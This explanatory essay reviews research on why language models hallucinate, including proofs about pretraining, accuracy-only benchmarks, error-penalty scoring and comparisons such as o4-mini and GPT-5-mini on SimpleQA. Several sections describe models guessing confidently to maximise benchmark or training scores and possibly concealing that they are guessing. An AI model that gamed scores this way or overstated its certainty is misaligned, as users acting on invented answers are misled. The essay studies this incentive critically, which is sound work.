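"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining leaves a model prone to hallucinate about facts it has rarely seen. Accuracy-only grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, favours models that guess. Most influential benchmarks use this kind of grading, and developers choose their methods and models partly by the scores, so the guessing persists in the products people use.

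*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the preprint, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". On this account, pretraining starts the problem, and grading helps it persist through the later training that should remove it. People sometimes shorten this to the claim that benchmarks cause hallucinations, and the preprint's wording has probably encouraged them. The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), says that models hallucinate "because the training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty".

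### How pretraining leads to false statements

Some of the text that models learn from is false, and they repeat some of the errors. Kalai and colleagues wanted to prove that a well-trained model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only recites true sentences from its training data. But both would do badly at the pretraining task, which is to match the probabilities of the whole range of text that people write.

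The proof compares writing a valid text with recognising one. Kalai and colleagues take all the plausible texts a model might write and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They then imagine an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training data, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The model counts as calling a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

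err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last two terms are usually small corrections.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. The |E| errors share that half equally, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). Suppose a model gives one of them a probability above 1/|E|. That mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its test error rate.

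A model can also fail the test by giving valid texts too little probability. If it matches its training data well, low-probability texts make up about the same share of its output as of the data. Each of these texts has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the low-probability output must be false.

The correction δ measures how far the model is from such a match. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of the training data above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a model put too much total probability on the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down together would improve its predictions.

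A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 15% of the test and δ is 1%, at least (2 × 15) − 0.5 − 1 = 28.5% of its answers about birthdays will be false.

The theorem also helps to explain why models rarely misspell words but often invent dates. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a valid spelling it has never seen. It can't do the same for birthdays, which follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to sorting photos of pets, where a program can learn to tell cats from dogs but could never learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

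Other mistakes happen because the model is badly suited to a task that does have a pattern. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models read tokens, not single letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't match its training text well. The theorem therefore describes what to expect after pretraining, and post-training can move a model away from matching that text.

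### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more specific result about facts with no pattern, which a model can know only if it has seen them. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species she hasn't seen.

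Facts that appear only once in the training data provide the same kind of estimate of how many facts are missing from it. With at least 99% probability, according to Kalai and colleagues,

err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples that are the only mention of their fact, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Models seldom make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the training data many times.

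The corrections can be large. The term that contains N is half a percentage point with a billion examples but nearly 12 points with a million, which would reduce the 20% minimum to about 8%.

The theorem holds no matter how many examples of people saying "I don't know" the training data contains. Those examples show what other people don't know, so a model that learns to abstain as often as they do still hasn't learned which facts are missing from its own training.

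The theorem applies to an idealised setting in which each answer is random, each fact has only one wording, and people ask about the same things that the training data covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these assumptions fail. The theorem also doesn't explain every common hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The researchers suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

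### An experiment with small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested an earlier version of this result, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. The final version of Miao and Kearns's study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026.

Miao and Kearns began with simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. The models learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers varied how often records were repeated, which changed the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

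This supports the link between one-off facts and hallucination. Under the short version of the rule, 100% one-off facts should mean 100% hallucination, but the rate was only about half that. The full theorem allows for the difference by subtracting the model's miscalibration, which also rose in the experiment. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore not a firm minimum for a real model.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, each with seven details such as a name, a birth date and an employer. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. In one run, the researchers repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. The hallucination rate of one model, T5-small, fell by about 40%, although the model had seen no new facts. The repetition had made it overconfident about some facts, so it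 wrote about those more often and less often about facts it had only partly learned.

Late repetition helped the two T5 models but made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucination rates by 8% to 10%. Repetition may also bias a model towards writing about the repeated facts.

The researchers also measured how often T5-small correctly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slightly but hallucinations stayed high, whereas with it hallucinations fell and accuracy levelled off. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model that hallucinated more.

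The study isn't fully independent of the theory. It lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. The models are also tiny by current standards, and all of the experiments concern where hallucinations come from rather than whether benchmarks help them persist.

### Mistakes about facts the model knows

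Models also make false statements when they have the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, without web access, to pick the right scientist in 2,925 such questions. Depending on the model and its settings, 2.5% to 37.2% of the answers were wrong.

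Hu and colleagues also asked the model about the deciding facts separately. In many cases, it answered correctly and still chose the wrong scientist. They think that a strong association from pretraining, such as one between a famous name and a field it often appears alongside, can outweigh the detail that should settle the question.

The models made similar mistakes on a set of 500 questions about everyday choices. A question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. The number of wrong answers ranged from 18 for Gemini to 182 for DeepSeek.

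This sort of mistake doesn't come from guessing at a missing fact, so rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" might not help much. The result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who also list poor models among the causes of error. Hu and colleagues made the models choose between two options, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would have abstained if allowed to. Some people would also call these mistakes failures of reasoning rather than hallucinations. But they are a reason to doubt that changing the grading would remove most false answers.

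### Why a guess always beats "I don't know"

With accuracy-only grading, an abstention always scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a benchmark grades only accuracy, the expected score of a guess is its probability of being right, and "I don't know" scores 0. Some plausible answer is right, so at least one candidate must have a probability above 0. However little a model knows about a question, there is therefore always some guess with a higher expected score than "I don't know".

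Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can correctly answer 60 of them. On each of the other 40, its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it abstains on the 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, on average it gets 4 more right, so it scores 64 and makes 36 errors. A reader who sees only the scores will conclude that the version that guesses is better.

The guessing version would even rank above a model that knows more. A model that knows 63 of the answers and abstains on the rest scores 63, while the guessing version, which knows 60, scores 64 and gets 36 questions wrong.

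Even a wild guess raises the expected score. OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" as someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model did this for 3,650 people, it would on average score 10 points and give 3,640 wrong answers.

The proof does more to explain why a model might guess than why it would hide that it is guessing. On a multiple-choice test, a model could write "I'm not certain, but my best guess is C" and get full marks if C is right. Accuracy-only grading neither rewards nor penalises the warning. Length limits, or graders who look for a confident tone, could give the model a separate reason to leave it out.

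The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the idea that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing is old, and that the new part is the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had already noticed that right-or-wrong grading doesn't measure hallucination. They complain that researchers responded by building separate hallucination tests, which get little attention. They quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reported that such tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

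### How common accuracy-only grading is

To find out how widespread the incentive is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. HELM's Capabilities leaderboard and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-source models, each combine existing benchmarks. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a benchmark of their own.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
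|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A little |
| BBH | A selection of difficult tasks | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | None |
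| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | None |

Even WildBench, which uses an AI judge to grade each answer from 1 to 10, may discourage abstaining. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, which would cover most abstentions. A fair answer with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A partly invented answer can therefore score higher than "I don't know".

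Companies report results on several of these benchmarks besides GPQA. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro also included results on SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on both, as well as on IFEval and MATH.

The review is convincing about these ten leaderboards, but the sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves. HELM's wider collection includes tests that do reward abstention. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the right answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

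The ten benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble situations where people worry about hallucination. One IFEval task is to summarise a web page in more than 300 words without using a comma. A model that fails may have written nothing false, and it has no gap in its knowledge to admit. A failed repair on SWE-bench is usually a mistake in the code. If accuracy scores encourage models to invent birthdays, most of that pressure probably comes from tests of knowledge, such as Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

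Humanity's Last Exam reports accuracy and also calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Most models had calibration errors above 70%. But as Kalai and colleagues explain, calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong would have a calibration error of zero if it reported 0% confidence each time.

The review leaves out Arena, which has no answer key and so no fixed score for an abstention. Visitors can vote for "I don't know" over a confident answer that looks wrong. How often they do so depends on their taste and on what they can check, and can't be inferred from the proof about guessing.

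### Two OpenAI models with opposite habits

Two small OpenAI models show that accuracy can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Graded on accuracy alone, o4-mini scores 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini. It gave about 200 more right answers but also about 2,400 more wrong ones, or 12 extra errors for each extra right answer. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

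When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and the older o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead in accuracy therefore came from GPT-5-mini's abstentions and doesn't seem to reflect greater knowledge.

OpenAI's earlier figures for the same comparison differ by a few points but show the same pattern. In them, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and GPT-5's small reasoning model got 22% right and 26% wrong.

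### Whether the scores decide how models behave

The proof and the two OpenAI models show that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing, but not that this reward changes the models people use. That would require scores to influence what developers do. Kalai and colleagues wrote that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms, but they cited no source for this claim, which is the weakest part of their argument.

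One experiment shows that accuracy can give developers a reason to reject a method that reduces hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With xAI's Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%. Accuracy fell for the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested too. A team that had promised its managers a higher SimpleQA score might well drop the method, though the researchers didn't document a company doing so.

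GPT-5-mini is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI released it after o4-mini, even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA and abstained about 24 times as often. OpenAI's written rules for its models already rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Evidently a company can make a model guess much less while public benchmarks still reward guesses. Kalai and colleagues themselves wrote that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, a drop that happened under the same kind of grading.

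The grading may still have an effect. Hallucination might have fallen faster if the main benchmarks had rewarded abstention, and a company may accept a lower score on SimpleQA more readily than on a benchmark it puts at the top of a launch announcement. To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need to know which methods companies considered and why they rejected some, which companies rarely publish.

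Private training rewards are another possible cause of guessing, and they could have a more direct effect than any leaderboard. In reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, developers often reward a right answer with 1 and anything else with 0. Suppose a model is given a hard question 20 times, abstains ten times and guesses ten times, and one guess is right. Many training methods compare each response's reward with the average, which here is 0.05. The right guess scores above the average, so training makes it more likely. The nine wrong guesses and ten abstentions all score 0, which is below the average, so training makes them less likely. After many questions like this, the model will hardly ever abstain.

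In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala first explained that current evaluations treat "I don't know" and errors alike, then concluded, "Post-training penalizes 'I don't know' as badly as errors." Evaluations and post-training are separate causes, however. If a company's private rewards teach its model to guess, changing the public benchmarks will help only if the company also changes those rewards.

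Right-or-wrong scoring in benchmarks may well encourage its use in training, since a team that wants a higher benchmark score has a reason to train with the same rule. The two may also have a common cause. A program can easily check millions of answers against an answer key, which makes right-or-wrong scoring attractive for both training and testing. In that case, different companies' models would end up guessing in the same way even if nobody published a leaderboard.

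Some evidence suggests that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options were a good guide to how often each was right, but they became a worse guide after reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that accuracy-only scoring was responsible, because the reward in reinforcement learning can come from human preferences as well as answer keys. Post-training has also improved models in some ways, such as making them repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often.

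Users may also push companies towards guessing, because many people dislike a chatbot that keeps saying it doesn't know. In an online discussion titled *Why language models hallucinate*, a commenter called didibus argued that constant refusals get tiresome and that users would rather see a guess and judge it for themselves. This is only one person's comment, but it fits Wu and Aji's finding that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short, since abstentions are usually very short.

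If customers leave a chatbot that abstains too often, a company has a commercial reason to make it guess, and new benchmarks won't remove that reason. This pressure may be weaker than benchmark abstention rates suggest, though. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, but few people ask about facts as obscure as the years a little-known politician was vice-president. A model that abstains only when it doesn't know the answer would do so much less often on ordinary questions.

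Whether users want a guess also depends on what they will do with the answer. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can check a guess in seconds and loses little if it is wrong. Someone asking about the weight limit of a lift may act on the answer without checking it. People rarely say how sure they need the chatbot to be, so a model that always guesses will guess in both cases, and a wrong answer could lead the second person to overload the lift.

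## Scores that penalise wrong answers

A benchmark can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". Some school exams do this, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a student should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same, and want models to be told the penalty in advance.

### How sure a model needs to be

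Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining if this is more than 0. Since p − L(1 − p) equals p(1 + L) − L, that happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

| Points lost for an error (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
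|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 9, one error cancels out nine right answers. Much smaller penalties are enough to discourage wild guesses. If a model's guesses are right 10% of the time, guessing lowers its score on average once the penalty is more than 1/9.

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. The two systems also rank models in the same order, because subtracting 0.75 from the partial-credit score for each question and multiplying by 4 gives the penalty score.

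Under either system, a model needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose it estimates 90% on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model will answer these questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

### Telling models the penalty

A model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't disclosed to it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question includes the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. For a penalty of 1, the question might state that a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

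One experiment tested whether different scoring would favour a method that makes a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. It used the SimpleQA questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model checked whether its own two answers agreed, and GPT-4.1 marked the results.

The researchers first asked the plain questions, then asked them again with the scoring rules added. According to the notes on the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the models answered the plain questions only once, and the researchers rescored those answers for each penalty. Each cell in the table shows a model's average score without the method and then with it.

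| Model | Plain question, L = 0 | Plain question, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

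With plain questions and no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy. The method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, but its wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%. With an open rubric and no penalty, Gemini's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

The 0.61 and the 0.73 come from different prompts and different methods, so that rise doesn't mean that abstaining can improve accuracy. When wrong answers carry no penalty, the open rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess, which a method that abstains would break. The researchers therefore used a different second step for this condition, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The version that scored 0.73 may have been wrong on as many as 27% of the questions, about three times as many as the version that scored 0.61.

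Kalai and colleagues concluded that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the method. This is fair if "the method" means asking twice and then doing whatever the rules reward. But a benchmark can also reward abstention without stating its rules. In the table, the method raised all four scores with a penalty of 1, even though the plain questions didn't mention the penalty.

Stating the rules also made the models more careful, even without the method. Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty was stated. In all but one case, models abstained more as the required confidence increased.

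The four models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the method, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted.

From the rounded figures in the table, Gemini 3 Pro's plain answers would score about −0.13 at a penalty of 3 and −1.81 at a penalty of 9. With the method, these scores rise to about 0.34 and −0.20. Gemini was right on about 87% of the questions it still answered, which is above the 75% needed to break even at a penalty of 3 but below the 90% needed at a penalty of 9. A model can make the same mistake twice, so agreement between its answers is only limited evidence that they are right.

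The experiment shows which version of a model would score higher under each rule, but not how training on those scores would change a model. It also covers only one set of questions and one simple method, though Kalai and colleagues note that better methods exist. (The notes on the code list GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5. This hardly affects the argument, since the researchers compared each model with itself.)

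### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, penalises wrong answers in one of its own benchmarks. The benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or date, and models must answer from memory without searching the web.

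The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but they don't say how much an error costs. Another AI model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, which cancels out one right answer, and the result is multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, or that it never answered.

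Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the questions a model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the rest. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although a user would see an error only one time in ten. A model with 10 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 60 abstentions has a rate of only 33%, but gives three times as many wrong answers.

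When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 points, despite a lower accuracy of 36%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but scored higher than GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%.

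A model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treated this as a weakness of their score and suggested halving the penalty in a future version, which would lower the confidence threshold from 50% to 33%. But this ranking also reflects how the models behaved. For a user who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, 33 of the 36 models were no more useful on these questions than one that never answered.

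### What the 86% figure for GPT-5.5 means

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest so far, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. On the other 6%, it either abstained or gave a partly right answer.

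The table shows hallucination rates for models from five companies. The figures for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from their accuracy and main scores.

| Model | Company | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Original, November 2025 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Original, November 2025 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic | Original, November 2025 | about 49% |
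| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Original, 2026 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | Original, 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Original, 2026 | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Original, 2026 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | v1.1, October 2026 | about 70% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | v1.1, October 2026 | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | v1.1, October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | v1.1, October 2026 | 4% |

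The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision with 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added others, so the scores aren't directly comparable with earlier results.

In the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. If the main score works as before, Claude got 22% of the questions wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its main score isn't among the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is a poor guide to a model's usefulness unless readers also see its accuracy.

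### Which scores now penalise errors

Artificial Analysis has also added the test to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average that it uses to rank models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the index dropped three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and AA-Omniscience was among the replacements. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) for another 5%.

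The 5% has more effect than it may seem to. Suppose a model gets 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right and abstains on the other 1,200. One more right answer would add 10/3,000, or about 0.0033 points, to its index score. One wrong answer would subtract 5/1,200, or about 0.0042 points. An error therefore lowers the score by 1.25 times as much as a right answer raises it, so answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than about 56% likely to be right.

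Seven of the index's other eight tests, which together carry 70% of the weight, give a failed task zero, the same score as leaving it undone. They include a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Many of the others involve writing code or completing office tasks, where invented facts are less of a concern than on a quiz. Still, a model can guess freely and do well overall. GPT-5.5 led the index by 3 points in April 2026 despite its 86% hallucination rate.

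Companies' own reports also vary in whether they penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists AA-Omniscience only as one of the ten tests averaged in the index. Google DeepMind (2025) ranked 15 models by overall accuracy in its FACTS tests of factual reliability, three months after the preprint on hallucination criticised this kind of ranking.

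Harvey LAB-AA, a newer test that Artificial Analysis runs on 120 legal tasks, gives a task zero if the finished work contains a material hallucination, such as an invented fact, even if the work passes every other check. But the score can't go below zero, so a model that would otherwise hand in nothing can't lower its score by attempting the task.

### Whether models have become more careful

Between November 2025 and 2026, hallucination rates on the original AA-Omniscience questions fell from 64% for xAI's Grok 4 to 17% for Grok 4.20, and from about 49% for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus to 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's rate rose slightly, from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI researchers had argued for penalising errors. These comparisons use different models and settings, so they don't isolate the effect of any one change.

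OpenAI's models did give fewer wrong answers, from about 49% of all the questions for GPT-5 to about 37% for GPT-5.5, mainly because GPT-5.5 answered more of them correctly. Artificial Analysis attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge and found only a modest reduction in hallucination. A company can therefore reduce errors without making its model more likely to abstain.

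xAI's improvement is the most suggestive, because it is large and followed the launch of a test that penalises errors. But xAI may have been responding to complaints from customers, or a change it made for another reason may have had this effect. Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a rate of 26% when the test launched, so Anthropic had built a fairly cautious model before it could aim for a good score on AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues, in their summary for OpenAI, also described GPT-5 as hallucinating significantly less than before, and that model came out before the test did.

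Errors have also fallen on tests that report accuracy. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's when the models could search the web and 35% lower when they relied on memory. So a fall in errors after a benchmark introduces a penalty isn't enough to show that the penalty caused it.

A company could test the effect directly by training two copies of a model identically, then choosing the final settings of one by its accuracy and those of the other by a score that penalises wrong answers. If the second copy made fewer errors when people asked ordinary questions, the scoring rule would be the likely cause. None of the published experiments described here has run this test.

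### Objections to error penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that no single penalty suits every use. Even on a single question, such as the weight limit of a lift, an answer that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, but a penalty of 1 treats all mistakes alike.

The choice of penalty can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and lower if it is more, according to the approximate figures for both models. Someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Claude, while someone who will act on the answer without checking it might prefer Carbon. Reporting scores at several penalties would help both users, but it would also make it harder to name one winner.

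Another objection, which Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge, is that plain questions are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A user who asks about a medicine expects the chatbot to realise that a mistake could be serious. An open rubric doesn't test whether it can, because the rubric states the stakes. A benchmark could instead ask plain questions and give each its own penalty, but someone would have to decide how harmful each mistake is.

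Models might also learn to abstain only when told the scoring rules. Grok 4's jump from 0.02 to 0.22 came from stating the rules alone, and GPT-5-mini's errors on SimpleQA rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when the researchers told it to guess. Kalai and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, since people also guess more in exams than in everyday conversation. But a company could train a model to follow scoring instructions perfectly without changing its everyday answers. AA-Omniscience has a milder version of this problem, because its instructions encourage abstention, unlike most users' questions. Testing the same model with and without the instructions would show how much of its caution depends on them.

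Penalties also increase the effect of marking mistakes on scores. If a grader wrongly rejects a right answer, the model loses 1 point on an ordinary benchmark but 10 on one with a penalty of 9. Such mistakes are a risk on questions that need an exact answer. Under AA-Omniscience's marking instructions, for example, "1.5" is wrong when the correct software version is "1.5.0". OpenAI found serious faults in many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and a penalty would have made those faults distort the scores more.

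People often want something between a confident answer and "I don't know". AA-Omniscience's instructions include an example in which a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted, so it earns the same score as one that names nobody. A student could check both names in a minute, but training a model to maximise this score wouldn't give it any extra reward for offering them.

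## Whether shared tests make different companies' models alike

A scoring rule that rewards guesses can make every company's model guess, but it usually doesn't push them towards the same guess. If the models often make the same mistakes, something other than the scoring rule is probably the cause.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it looked only at questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, a pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42.3%.

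Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Suppose two models err independently on a four-option question and find the three wrong options equally tempting. Each model picks any given wrong option with probability 1/3, so the chance that they pick the same one is

(1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3

Researchers often express agreement beyond chance as a share of the most it could be:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

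On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models always make the same mistake. HELM's figure is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.40. The Open LLM Leaderboard's figure is about 0.34, with chance agreement of 12.7% because its questions have more options than HELM's.

But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin. Models that get it wrong might choose Sydney 75% of the time, Perth 15% and Darwin 10%. Two such models would choose the same wrong city with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 59.5%. That is almost the same as the average on HELM, even if the two models have no training in common.

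But the models may favour Sydney because they learned from the same web pages, which mention it more often than Canberra. A baseline that adjusts for tempting options can therefore hide some of the similarity that critics worry about.

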